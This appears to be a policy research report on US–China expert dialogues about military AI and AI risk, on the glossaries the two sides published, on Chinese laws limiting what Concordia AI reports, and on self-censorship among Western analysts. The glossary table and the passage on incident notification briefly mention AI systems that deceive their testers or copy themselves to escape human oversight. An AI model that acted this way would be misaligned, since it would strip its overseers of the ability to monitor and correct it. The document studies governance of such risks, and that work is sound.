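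Xiao seems to have wanted to go further. In the webinar she suggested that China and the United States could agree on a joint glossary, since the five recognized nuclear powers had published one of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions. The two sides had not done so, but China Daily reported that the dialogue had produced "a shared glossary" and "a common framework", which would lead readers to expect definitions that both sides accept.

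| Term | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" | "Unacceptable" if lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve beyond human prediction; "acceptable" if always under human control |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have training and a tested weapon | "Not an official military term"; humans confirm critical steps, such as the target and the strike |
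| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | The system does not follow the objectives humans intended, or humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

### Autonomous weapons in a negotiation

The American entry, from a Pentagon directive, describes what a weapon does but leaves open whether anyone should be allowed to have it. The Chinese entry, from a paper that China submitted to UN talks in 2022, sorts weapons into those to prohibit and those to regulate. A weapon is "unacceptable" only if it has at least the five listed traits.

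Suppose a drone searches an area for tanks and attacks them without asking anyone, but its operator can call it off by radio. Under the American definition, it is an autonomous weapon. It isn't "unacceptable" under the Chinese one, because the operator can stop it and it attacks only tanks. So if a Chinese negotiator offered to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons, an American who had the Pentagon's definition in mind would greatly overestimate how much the ban would cover. It would apply only to machines that kill indiscriminately and cannot be switched off, which few armies would want. But the United States would be unlikely to propose a ban based on its own definition, since the Pentagon's directive subjects autonomous weapons to design rules and, in some cases, senior review, without banning them.

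Without the radio link, the drone fits neither Chinese category. It is no longer always under human control, so it can't be "acceptable", but it still attacks only tanks, so it isn't "unacceptable" either. The definition of "acceptable" also changes in translation. In the English glossary, an acceptable weapon must "allow human intervention at any time", while in the Tsinghua CISS original in Chinese, humans must be able to halt it (中止其运行) at any time. A weapon that an operator could redirect but not stop might meet the English definition but not the Chinese one.

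The Chinese explanation of "meaningful human control" is much stricter because it requires a human to confirm the target before the strike. That would rule out even the drone with a radio link. But the Chinese team presented this only as its own understanding of a scholars' concept, so it does not commit the People's Liberation Army. The American entry also comes from scholars, two analysts who wrote for CNAS in 2015. The Pentagon's phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment". Diplomats who put "meaningful human control" in an agreement would therefore be using a term that neither military has officially adopted.

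### Defining catastrophe and loss of control

The teams turned to AI risk at their 12th round, in Munich in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they proposed 20 terms and each side then defined nine of them. Brookings added nine terms to its glossary in March.

Two of the American additions have exact thresholds. A "catastrophic risk" is one that would permanently harm at least 20% of a country's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. An "existential risk" would do the same to the world. The Americans cite a book on US defence planning in the 1960s, when officials used similar percentages to decide how much damage a nuclear counterattack had to threaten.

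Most AI researchers usually use "existential risk" to mean extinction or something close to it, but under these thresholds harm to about 1.6 billion people would be enough. The national threshold also depends on a country's population. A disaster that permanently harmed 100 million people would be catastrophic in the United States, where that is over a quarter of the population. In China it would affect about 7%, and would qualify only if it also did enough damage to infrastructure or the environment.

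The entries on loss of control came later. Li Qiang, a scholar of military law, wrote the Chinese one, *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which Tsinghua CISS published on 20 January 2026. Brookings added a term to its own glossary the same day, almost certainly the American entry on loss of control. Li found no established definition of the phrase in Chinese writing on AI, so he worked from the ordinary meaning of "control" and from version 2.0 of TC260's framework.

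Li's definition is broader than the American one. It would cover a delivery robot that takes a wrong turn, because the robot has failed to follow the objectives humans intended, even if someone can switch it off at once. Li also includes terrorists using a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Western writers generally call that misuse, because the model is doing what a person asked. The English version is also confusing because it warns of what may happen "without insufficient management", which is the opposite of the Chinese meaning.

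Suppose the two governments promised to notify each other of every loss-of-control incident. American officials would expect reports about models that had deceived their testers or copied themselves. Chinese officials applying Li's definition could also report malfunctioning robots and terrorists' chatbot sessions, and could accuse Washington of hiding such cases when it had not counted them as loss of control. But the second half of Li's definition, about humans being unable to oversee a system and intervene, is close to the American entry, so negotiators could start there and deal with malfunctions and misuse separately.

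Li's legal suggestion could cause more trouble. He proposes borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. The stricter test, "effective control", requires proof that the state directly ordered the act in question. Li doesn't draw this conclusion, but a military lawyer on either side could use the same test to argue that a government isn't responsible for an attack its AI system made without orders.

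### Proposals for avoiding a crisis

In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson tried to give the two sides a common way of thinking about military accidents. She divided a crisis into four phases: a technical failure or a government's decision starts it, the AI-enabled system acts, the action does damage, and the other country responds. Governments could then rank the dangers by probability times seriousness, by the number of ways they might come about, or by how soon the technology will be ready. Sisson admitted that there is no accepted method for estimating the probabilities.

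Kahl, Xiao and Sun Chenghao of CISS each signed a separate reply, and they disagreed about what makes an agreement difficult. Kahl emphasized verification, because an inspector can't easily tell a drone with AI software from one without it, and a close enough inspection might expose secrets. He proposed modest steps, such as giving notice of exercises with drone swarms and pledging not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. Xiao thought the main obstacle was mistrust, and most of the actions she blamed for it were American, such as export controls and blacklists of Chinese companies. Sun argued that the human who supposedly controls a weapon often gives only formal approval and has little real chance to intervene.

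CISS has also published collections by Chinese authors alone. Its Chinese-language report *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) followed the 14th round and covers the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. In it, Xiao regrets that governments have moved from AI "safety" to AI "security", and cites Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Both English words translate as *anquan*, so the old and new names are identical in Chinese (人工智能安全研究所), and she has to add the new English name in brackets to show the change.

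In the June 2026 report, five Chinese members wrote on subjects from AI safety to disinformation. Sun called a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, though he wanted other nuclear powers to accept the principle of human control. Qi Haotian of Peking University proposed an emergency channel that officials would use only to establish whether a dangerous AI malfunction was real or faked and whether it was spreading, leaving blame for later. Dong wanted the governments to have a few hours to check a suspected deepfake before responding. These ideas are practical, but the report doesn't show whether any American participant supports them.

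### How little concerns loss of control

"Control" appears throughout these publications, usually in a military sense. The American glossary's definition of an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" includes one in which governments can no longer tell which of their own actions will escalate it. The AI in such a crisis might be working as its designers intended. The publications give much less space to the kind of loss of control that worries frontier AI researchers.

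| Publication | Authors | Content on loss of control over frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and Allen, 2020 | One from each side | None |
| *Laying the groundwork*, April 2024 | Brookings | None |
| First glossaries, August 2024 | Each side separately | No entry |
| Risk glossaries, 2025–2026 | Each side separately | One entry each |
| *Steps toward AI governance* | Two Americans and two Chinese, in signed parts | One paragraph by Kahl; brief remarks by Xiao |
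| CISS report on misuse, March 2026 | Chinese members | Mainly about misuse by people |
| CISS report, June 2026 | Chinese members | Brief mentions by Xiao and Sun |

The participants' views on artificial general intelligence (AGI) help explain why the subject came up so late. At the January 2025 webinar, Ryan Hass of Brookings said his Chinese colleagues seemed more sceptical that AGI would arrive soon, or at all. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity expert on the Chinese team, did not expect current methods to lead to it. Dong linked the scepticism to a Chinese view of intelligence as something that grows through experience, and to investors who want quick profits. The second explanation is easier to believe, because Chinese scientists disagree fiercely about the question, as Xiao pointed out.

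Interest has grown since then. Tsinghua CISS listed the terminology of loss of control among the main subjects of the last two rounds in *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026). In an article that CISS republished in September 2026, Xiao noted that the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu had begun to speak publicly about artificial general intelligence and safety testing.

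### Two accounts and a private record

The organizers describe their meetings somewhat differently. Brookings calls the subject AI and "national security", while CISS usually calls it AI and "international security", which sounds less like a discussion of China's own armed forces. Brookings wrote that the teams had met in neutral countries, although the first round took place in Beijing. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Hass and his colleague David Edelman discussed the dialogue in terms of cyberattacks, biological weapons and accidental war, and did not mention loss of control. They were speaking at a UN conference on AI and security, which may explain their choice of topics, but people who rely on Brookings alone would miss the dialogue's recent change of subject.

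Both accounts leave out most of what the participants said to each other. Meserole defended the secrecy in the webinar. He thought that publishing nothing for the first year took pressure off the conversation and helped people who had little reason to trust one another. Edelman argued that governments need "total deniability", so that they can watch experts test an idea and walk away if they dislike it. He added that officials have little time for long discussions and detailed studies, so they rely on outside experts for some of that work. Hass called the Biden administration's one official meeting with China on AI "shambolic", because the two sides had arrived expecting different agendas.

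These are good reasons for the experts to talk in private, but outsiders can read only what each side was willing to publish. What the Chinese team published is probably close to what its government would accept. CISS does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, and its entry on autonomous weapons repeats the government's position. The Chinese glossary is therefore a good guide to what a Chinese diplomat would say, but it reveals little about what Chinese officers or scientists privately fear. The American team includes former officials and also relies heavily on government definitions, but it had more published military policy to draw on. When a journalist asked the webinar panel how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution replied that the United States had published its policies while the dialogue was "still waiting"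 for Chinese ones. None of the Chinese panellists answered the question.

The exercises that Schneider designed may contain the most revealing material. She wrote crisis scenarios without saying which country had made the mistake, and at some meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides also took turns proposing scenarios. She said the differences between their choices revealed a lot about what each side considered most dangerous, but she did not say what those differences were.

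Meserole said that before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos describing how each thought AI systems could fail. He considered these memos especially valuable because a country that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety. The memos would also be better evidence of what the Chinese experts understood in 2019 than anything the dialogue has published, but the teams have kept them private.

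## Legal and political limits on groups that report from inside China

Several laws restrict what people in China may send abroad, and they describe the forbidden material very broadly. People there who write for foreigners therefore have less choice about what to keep private than the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had with their papers. These laws matter especially for Concordia AI, because one of its main activities is explaining China to foreigners. There are no public reports of the authorities using any of these laws against it.

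### What the laws cover

| Law | In force since | Key wording | What it might cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas NGO Law | 1 January 2017 | Foreign nonprofits may not engage in or fund "political activities" (Article 5). Chinese groups may not take money or commissions from foreign nonprofits that have not registered or filed with the police (Article 32) | A grant from an unregistered foreign foundation |
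| Data Security Law | 1 September 2021 | "Data" means any record of information (Article 3). "Core data" includes data bearing on national security or major public interests (Article 21) | A dataset sent to a foreign partner |
| Anti-Espionage Law, revised | 1 July 2023 | Espionage includes illegally giving foreigners documents, data or materials "related to national security and interests" (Article 4) | Notes from an interview with an official |
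| State Secrets Law, revised | 1 May 2024 | State bodies must protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if leaked (Article 64) | An unpublished draft of a standard |

Before the 2023 revision, the corresponding clause of the Anti-Espionage Law covered only state secrets and intelligence. The Supreme People's Court had defined "intelligence" loosely in 2001, as matters of national security and interests that are not yet public or that, under the relevant rules, should not be made public. Under that definition, a document may count as intelligence even if it is already online.

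China has since loosened some rules and tightened others. In March 2024 the CAC made it easier to send data abroad. Companies now have to treat data as "important", and so subject to a security review, only if officials have told them it is or have published a notice saying so. Detailed regulations under the State Secrets Law followed that September. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered new Chinese export controls on AI and said in its headline that they were "not the end of open weight", meaning models that anyone can download.

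### Why vague terms matter more than penalties

Under China's Criminal Law, a person who gives state secrets or intelligence to foreigners can go to prison for life. Someone who writes about AI standards would have little reason to worry about this penalty if the law made clear what was forbidden, but phrases such as "national security and interests" are vague. Officials decide afterwards what they cover, perhaps once relations with the United States have worsened or a foreign think tank has used the material in a way they dislike.

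An author in Beijing gains little by adding a paragraph about what the army is buying, but could lose the whole organization over it, so it is sensible to leave the paragraph out even if it would probably have been legal. Heavy penalties make even a small risk worth avoiding. If the rules were clear, though, heavy penalties would deter people only from what the rules forbid.

The influence of vague laws is also hard to measure, because when an author drops a subject out of caution, there is no court ruling or official order for an outsider to find.

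### The 2023 cases

In March 2023 Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies and people for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. That summer the city's statistics bureau fined the firm about $1.5 million for conducting unapproved surveys for foreigners. China released the last of the five in 2025. In May 2023 state television showed state security officers searching offices of Capvision, which arranges paid conversations between clients and industry experts. Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* lists the consultancy Bain & Co. as a third target that spring.

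The raids and searches came before the revised Anti-Espionage Law took effect, so the authorities did not need its broader wording to carry them out. Lesser-known rules can also matter, as the fine on Mintz shows. Anyone running a social survey in China for a foreign client needs official approval. In their May 2024 report for Concordia, Zhou, Ng and Tse complained that no poll on AI risk had a representative sample, and relied on polls by others. Concordia may have lacked the money to run its own poll, but it might also have needed permission to run one for foreigners.

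### How foreigners lost access to Chinese databases

Foreign researchers lost some of their sources in the same months. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) reports that overseas users said they had lost access to the financial data service Wind. The company database Tianyancha opened only from internet addresses in mainland China, and its competitor Qichacha began asking for a Chinese phone number. Georgetown's CSET confirmed in *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data* that it learned in March that its access to CNKI, China's main academic database, would change.

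That title comes from a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal's unnamed sources said that Beijing had acted at least partly because American think-tank reports had alarmed senior officials. They mentioned work by CSET and CNAS, particularly the CSET paper "Silicon Twist". "Silicon Twist" used thousands of purchasing records to trace how the Chinese military obtained American-designed AI chips, and suggested how Washington could stop it. In a passage quoted by Schneider and Zhang (2023), the Journal described a wider aim of controlling "narratives about China".

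The Journal's explanation is plausible but incomplete. CSET said it did not know what had triggered the restrictions. The CAC had begun reviewing large exports of data in September 2022, so database companies had a legal reason to close accounts regardless of what the think tanks published. Scholars quoted in Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* saw the restrictions as a defensive attempt to control the flow of raw data out of the country. The reports may have led officials to apply an existing rule more strictly. In a notice quoted by Bloomberg, the library of the University of California, Berkeley said that types of content "previously viewed as mundane" now needed government review, which fits that explanation.

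CNAS argued in *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) that the restrictions made both countries less safe, because rivals who know less about each other are more likely to miscalculate. CSET researchers wrote in Time that foreigners had lost access to contracts, patents, dissertations and conference proceedings, which analysts need to find out what the Chinese military buys and studies. Most Chinese papers on AI safety appear on international preprint sites that stayed open. Foreign readers can therefore follow China's safety research much more easily than its military AI, and this would be true even if all Chinese authors wrote freely.

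### What kind of organization Concordia is

Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise, but Xu's *An Insight into the Need for Introducing Legislation for Social Enterprises* found that no national law in China governed social enterprises or gave them a legal status of their own. Local governments and private platforms certify them instead, and their standards differ.

Beijing's city government defines a social enterprise as a body that puts social benefit first and pays for it by commercial means. Businesses registered in the city can apply for a certificate that lasts three years, according to China Development Brief's *Beijing government keen to see more social enterprises*. China Development Brief's *New certification for social enterprises announced* reported that an earlier Beijing scheme promised some funding, advice and help with office space. Companies and charities can also apply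 to a private national scheme. AVPN, an Asian network of social investors that helped judge the applicants, wrote in *China's Social Enterprise Certification* that the government did not recognize the scheme at the time.

A certificate of this kind gives its holder no special protection, and the ordinary law on companies or charities still applies. Most Chinese nonprofits need a government body to sponsor and supervise them, but companies do not. Concordia is probably a company, since it earns consulting fees and, according to the forum post *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, published its first report as Concordia Consulting in October 2023. If so, no ministry supervises it as a sponsor.

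In the May 2024 report, Zhou, Ng and Tse describe Concordia as "certified" and as independent, "not affiliated to or funded by any government or political group". They do not give its registered name, its legal type or the body that certified it, details foreign readers would need to look it up in a company register. A biography of Tse from April 2025, on a Singapore government website, places Concordia only in Beijing, while the later one at GovAI mentions offices in Beijing and Singapore. The Singapore office may therefore be fairly new, although short biographies often leave out such details. Neither biography makes clear whether that office is a separate legal entity. If it is, Concordia could sign contracts and store files there under Singapore law, but its staff in Beijing would still be subject to Chinese law.

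The authorities can also show displeasure without going to court. Tse is an expert for the think tank of the China Association for Science and Technology, an official body. He told The Cognitive Revolution that Concordia advises government bodies and takes part in national standards committees. In 2026, TC260 admitted Concordia to its new working group on AI safety. These positions are a large part of what makes Concordia useful to foreigners, and it could lose them without being accused of a crime.

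### Looking for missing subjects

If the laws or these positions limit what Concordia writes, the effect should be clearest on subjects Chinese officials find sensitive. The table covers the May 2024 report and several newsletters from 2025 and 2026.

| Subject | What Concordia published | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | The 2024 report excludes autonomous weapons, but cites an engineer at a Central Military Commission body who called loss of control an existential risk | Mostly missing |
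| Surveillance | Nothing in the 2024 report; a 2026 newsletter lists a ban on "large-scale unlawful surveillance" in a draft law by scholars | Missing, then neutral |
| Political censorship of models | Frequent mentions of "content security"; the word "censorship" does not appear in the 2024 report | Neutral |
| State security ministry | Its warnings about "cognitive and public opinion warfare" and about the AI agent OpenClaw | Neutral |
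| Named leaders | Summaries of speeches and visits; a heading that top leaders had not made AI safety a higher priority | No criticism of individuals |
| Companies | DeepSeek's "concrete safety measures" were "lacking" | Critical |

Zhou, Ng and Tse only partly explain how China censors training data. They report that a TC260 document of February 2024 required developers to check at least 4,000 samples of their training data and show that 96% were acceptable. But they do not explain what makes a sample fail, so a foreign reader would not learn that it can fail for expressing political opinions. In her talk for a Western audience later that year, Ng described the focus of the regulations as "social stability" and data security, which is accurate but also close to how an official would put it.

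Concordia AI reported in 2026 that scholars at Nanjing University wanted to limit the state's own use of AI, a bold proposal in China. It described those limits in half a sentence, and did not compare them with current police practice or point out that a ban on "unlawful" surveillance would still allow lawful surveillance. The same issue listed a paper from the National University of Defense Technology without mentioning that the university belongs to the military. It didn't describe the other institutions on the list either, so the omission may mean nothing.

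Concordia AI does publish some things that might embarrass China. In a newsletter on China's arms control white paper, it noted which AI dangers the government had left out. In September 2026 it asked in a headline whether it was safe for Chinese companies to give away their best models, a practice that Beijing encourages. If there is a limit on what it writes, it seems to apply to the party-state's leaders and own use of AI, and much less to gaps in government policy.

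### How authors abroad covered the same period

Wasil and Durgin's 2024 paper on extreme risks is the closest comparison to Concordia's publication, because it was written in the same year, had a similarly narrow subject and discussed the same TC260 document. Both publications reported the document's warning about long-term risks, but only Wasil and Durgin showed that its content rules were partly political. Concordia covered the document in a single slide, which still had room for the words "including political content".

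Broader foreign reports give much more space to political control. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) explains Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a cycle between control and growth. In the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Colville calls parts of the Chinese state's approach "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". CNAS's *Red Lines* (June 2026) found that Chinese models were becoming more closely aligned with the Party's ideology. Concordia's monitoring platform was testing many Chinese models around the same time, but it did not measure political bias. CNAS also had a reason to be selective, because it was asking how Chinese AI threatens the United States.

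The two sides also covered the same regulation on AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Singer and Sheehan (2026) introduced the draft by explaining that Chinese AI rules had begun with internet content controls and were now moving beyond them. When Concordia covered the final version in April, it went straight to the changes since the draft. That suits specialists who follow every issue, but newcomers would not get the background on censorship.

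### Narrow scope or caution

There is an innocent explanation for most of these gaps. Concordia's reports are about frontier AI safety, and a Western report on that subject might also omit police cameras and army drones. Zhou, Ng and Tse say in their opening slides that they exclude autonomous weapons, which someone trying to hide a gap would be unlikely to do. "Content security" is also the literal translation of a standard Chinese term (内容安全).

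The reports' scope is a good explanation for why they omit military AI, but a weaker one for how they describe censorship, because they cover the content rules and leave out only what the rules contain. Caution probably played some part in that, though not necessarily fear of prosecution, since an organization that advises regulators also has ordinary reasons to use the regulators' vocabulary.

The timing of the laws does little to show whether they affected Concordia's annual reports. All of the reports came out after the revised Anti-Espionage Law took effect, so there is no earlier edition for comparison. The revised State Secrets Law took effect 13 days before the May 2024 edition, whose summary was milder than the previous edition's. The law is unlikely to explain that change, because the blunt findings were still in the body of the report, where any official could read them.

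Better evidence would come from subjects that are both sensitive and clearly within Concordia's scope. Manipulation is one, since Concordia's platform began testing models for it in July 2026. If Concordia goes on to write about foreign governments that use AI to manipulate people but never about Chinese agencies that do so, scope can't explain the omission. Similarly, if its report on AI safety in Singapore discusses the Singaporean government's surveillance or military AI, a narrow definition of safety doesn't explain Concordia's silence about China's. Silence on both would show little, because Singapore also restricts political speech. Drafts with reviewers' comments, or accounts from former staff who now live abroad, would be more direct evidence.

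## Access to China and self-censorship among Western analysts

Western analysts do not live under the laws that restrict authors in Beijing, but many want to keep visiting China. They need a visa, usually an invitation from a Chinese institution, and people who will talk to them. Carnegie's account of how CnAISDA began, for example, relies on dozens of interviews. Chinese officials and hosts can withdraw this access without giving a reason, so an analyst may grow cautious without being threatened.

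### Why caution doesn't need a threat

Perry Link, an American scholar of Chinese literature, gave the classic account of self-censorship about China in *The Anaconda in the Chandelier*, a 2002 essay republished by ChinaFile. He compared the Chinese government's censorship power to a giant snake coiled in a chandelier. The snake rarely moves, but the people below adjust their behavior.

Link attributed this to the vagueness of China's accusations. In 2001 China arrested two sociologists, Gao Zhan, a legal resident of the United States, and Li Shaomin, an American citizen, and accused them of spying without making clear what they had done. If other scholars had known what led to the arrests, most could have concluded that they were safe. Since they didn't know, one young professor cancelled a research trip even though she studied the Tang dynasty, which ended in 907. Scholars with no Chinese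 background were cautious too. In 1999 a leading American specialist turned down a television interview about Falun Gong, a religious movement that China was suppressing, because he wanted to keep doing fieldwork there.

Link thought that such habits eventually stop feeling like caution. He found it harder than it should have been to contradict what Beijing called a "fundamental principle", and he noticed that "Taiwan independence" had come to sound negative to China specialists. An AI analyst who has spent years in dialogues with Chinese institutions might similarly come to feel that asking about surveillance is rude.

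Link's evidence was a set of stories, many of them about people he knew. He admitted that the effect was hard to measure because no scholar likes to confess to self-censorship. He also left his friends' names out of the essay, and said this was an example of his own caution.

### What the surveys found

Greitens and Truex published the first systematic figures on repression of China scholars in *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2019). In 2018 they emailed 1,967 social scientists and historians who studied China from outside the mainland, most of them in the United States. They received 562 replies, a response rate of 28.6%. About 5% of respondents who were not Chinese citizens reported trouble getting a visa in the previous ten years, and 12 people believed China had blacklisted them. About 9% said the authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning. Scholars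 were warned directly that their work was sensitive in 9% of cases, and a colleague was warned about it in 12%.

One respondent's experience shows how hard it can be to interpret a visa problem. The scholar had been invited to a conference and assured that the authorities approved, but also listed a short trip to a second city on the visa form. Consular staff phoned the scholar and both hosts, and never issued the visa. The scholar guessed that the foreign ministry had not given its approval in time. That may be right, but someone who had recently published a critical article would probably have suspected that the article was the reason.

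Greitens and Truex concluded that repressive experiences were "rare but real". Caution was much more common. Two-thirds of respondents thought their own research was at least somewhat sensitive, although 68% of the sample had never had a direct sign of this from the Chinese government. Link would have predicted that gap. 70% agreed that self-censorship was a problem in the field, but this figure measures scholars' opinion of their field, not how many of them censor themselves. Only 20% rated political pressure from China as a very important influence on their research and publications, compared with 41% for the demands of tenure and promotion.

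Scholars with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. But even if nobody who ignored the survey had been invited to tea, the 51 who reported an invitation would be 2.6% of everyone contacted.

Ito, Lim and colleagues asked China scholars in Japan many of the same questions in March 2025 (*Research Constraints and Scholarly Response*, 2026).

| | Mostly Western institutions, 2018 | Japan, 2025 |
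|---|---|---|
| Replies | 562 of 1,967 | 362 of 574 |
| Denied access to archives or materials | 21% | 7.5% |
| Authorities approached a Chinese contact | 12% | 7.7% |
| Temporary detention or physical threat | 2.5% | 3% |
| Described their research in different words | 48.9% | 16.6% |
| Changed their focus to something less sensitive | 23.7% | 13.8% |
| Gave up a project because it was sensitive | 15.5% | 10.5% |

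The lower figures from Japan are not evidence that conditions improved, as nearly half of the scholars surveyed there worked in history, literature or philosophy, and only 35% had made a research visit to mainland China since January 2020. The Japanese survey is still the best test of Link's idea, because it asked whether other people's misfortunes had influenced respondents. After reports that China had detained scholars based in Japan, 32% said the cases had affected their choice of topic at least to some degree, about ten times the share who had faced detention or threats themselves. Even in Japan, one respondent received a warning, through a mutual acquaintance, from a Chinese embassy diplomat who thought the research could harm friendship between the two countries.

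None of these figures is about AI policy analysts, and there seems to be no survey of them. The closest is *American International Relations and Security Programs Focused on China* (Berris, Costigan and colleagues, 2021), which is based on a survey of American institutions in December 2020. Of the 82 that replied, 27 were think tanks. Seventeen institutions commented on difficulties with visas or permission to visit, and 13 cited fears for their staff's safety. Several mentioned Michael Kovrig, a Canadian whom China had detained two years earlier. He worked for a think tank, the International Crisis Group, so his situation was closer to an AI analyst's than most of the academic cases were.

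AI analysts probably run into fewer problems than historians, because they seldom need archives and Beijing wants foreign AI experts at its conferences. But they may also have more to lose, since an analyst known for inside knowledge of Chinese policy needs regular meetings. In January 2024, Truex doubted in *Researching China in Hard Times* that the findings of the 2018 survey still held, and wrote that scholars no longer knew where the boundaries were.

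### Four ways access can affect a report

An analyst may avoid a topic altogether to keep access to China. Among the 61 scholars in Japan who considered their own research highly sensitive, 36% listed keywords about diplomacy and 30% about the military or security. AI governance overlaps with both. But an analyst may also leave out military AI because other people specialise in it. There is some evidence against strong self-censorship, since Singer and Sheehan write openly about censorship and Singer still convenes dialogues with Chinese experts.

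Analysts may also soften their wording. The 48.9% in the table had described a project differently while in China, but that does not mean they changed what they published. Many of Greitens and Truex's respondents thought that choosing words carefully during fieldwork was acceptable, and often necessary to protect the people they spoke to, but that changing a conclusion to please the Party was not. They disagreed about public commentary, and some saw no duty to write critical opinion pieces. Much of the influential writing on AI policy is commentary or think-tank reports, so the academic rule against altering findings offers less protection there.

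Relying on a few hosts can skew a report even if its author doesn't self-censor. The Chinese institutions that most often receive foreign AI safety experts, such as Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, are also the ones most interested in the subject. An analyst who meets only their staff may overestimate how much Chinese ministries and companies care about AI safety.

Analysts may also trust private remarks too much, because a confidential conversation feels more candid than a speech and takes more trouble to arrange. But Chinese experts know that foreign visitors report back to their governments, so a private remark can also be a message to those governments. Many of Berris and colleagues' respondents described Chinese counterparts who were reluctant to speak openly, and one wrote that partners "often have to perform with extreme caution". Readers are less able than the analyst to judge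 such remarks, because they can't check who said what.

### Three accounts of one conference

Three contributors to Asia Society's collection on the 2026 WAIC travelled to Shanghai for the conference. One of them, Alvin Wang Graylin, wrote that Chinese labs treated safety as complying with rules, and that contacts close to the regulators defined it as security and control of information. He thought proposals about loss of control were "unlikely to gain traction", and that cooperation against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects.

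Paul Triolo, who helped translate China's 2017 AI plan, reached a more hopeful conclusion than Graylin in the same collection. He called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and described a maturing network of safety institutions. Graylin relied largely on developers and on contacts near the regulators, while Triolo wrote mostly about Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua and Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing. Triolo's account was not entirely flattering, since he also noted that Shanghai AI Lab had no evident legal power to demand access to other companies' models.

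Concordia AI both took part in WAIC and reported on it. It published a conference recap on "key AI safety updates" and a separate article about its own forum, where speakers discussed open-weight models, global governance and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. A reader would conclude from Concordia's coverage that loss of control was actively discussed at WAIC, but from Graylin's that it hardly mattered. Both accounts could be right, because scientists at a safety forum can debate a danger that most company managers ignore.

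Graylin's report is weak evidence against the crude view that visitors come home with whatever picture suits their hosts. The evidence is weak because officials would have little reason to punish him for writing that they prioritize information security. His forecast now looks too pessimistic about talks. In September Concordia reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control risks, and the White House announced its dialogue with Beijing on "super intelligence". His description of what regulators enforce has proved more accurate.

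Private remarks influenced other parts of Graylin's account. Several people told him that American chip restrictions made AI less safe by leaving labs with too little computing power for tests. This may be true, but people who want more chips have an obvious reason to say it to an American visitor. He most often heard a request that Washington take Chinese companies off its restriction lists, and he later recommended a conditional trial of the idea. He also presented the case against it, including the objection that Beijing would give up little.

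Graylin was also careful with a claim he could compare with other evidence. Heads of labs told him that the government was not pressing them to stop releasing open-weight models, but Reuters and the Financial Times reported that officials were considering export controls on advanced ones. He suggested that the labs might not have been told, that officials might disagree, or that the planned controls might be narrow. In October Concordia wrote that new export controls would not end open-weight releases, which best fits the last explanation. The lab leaders had apparently been right about their own models, but anyone who relied on them alone would not have expected any controls.

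### Pressure in Washington, and the cost of staying away

Analysts in Washington face pressure in the other direction. For *Under Pressure* (2024), Cerny and Truex surveyed staff and associates of 102 American think tanks and similar organizations in 2023 and interviewed 55 foreign policy professionals. About 22% of the 495 survey respondents said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China. Of the 75 who described the pressure, 60 said it was to sound more hawkish. One recalled that senior colleagues at a think tank had suggested rewording a paper to make China seem a greater threat than the author believed it was.

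Half of the respondents, chosen at random, had to enter their names before answering. On most questions they did not give tougher answers than the other half, which suggests that most people were not exaggerating their hawkishness in public. Only people who reported pressure seemed to give tougher answers when they had to identify themselves. This result is tentative because the question about pressure came at the end, after half the sample had given their names, which may have affected who answered yes.

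Outright misrepresentation seems to have been less common than what Cerny and Truex call "discourse mirroring", presenting a moderate proposal in the language of threat so that officials will listen. When a think-tank report opens with a stern paragraph about China, readers can't be sure whether it reflects the author's main belief or is meant to get officials' attention.

The evidence for this pressure comes from think tanks, where many AI policy analysts work, while the surveys about pressure from China covered mainly academics. But only 6.3% of the people invited to the Washington survey completed it, and both authors disclose that they are Democrats who have publicly expressed less confrontational views. Truex also co-wrote the 2018 survey, so the two sets of findings are not fully independent. The two pressures do not cancel out, because an analyst could leave both a criticism of Chinese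 hosts and a proposal for cooperation that might look naive in Congress out of the same report.

Staying away from China also causes errors. Truex complained that many of America's new "China experts" had never been there, spoke no Mandarin and treated their ignorance as proof that Beijing had not tainted them. One respondent to Berris and colleagues said that some analysts present a single Chinese document as the whole of China's plans, when such documents are often contributions to a debate. For example, CAICT ranked loss of control low, which is at odds with TC260's framework of the same year. A visitor might have asked both bodies about the difference. Analysts who work only from documents are still subject to the Chinese government's influence, because they depend on what it chooses to release and translate.

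### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is for a report to state who invited its authors, who arranged their meetings and whether officials sat in. Asia Society's collection identifies the contributors who went to Shanghai, but it doesn't state who hosted them or how many people phrases such as "multiple interlocutors" refer to.

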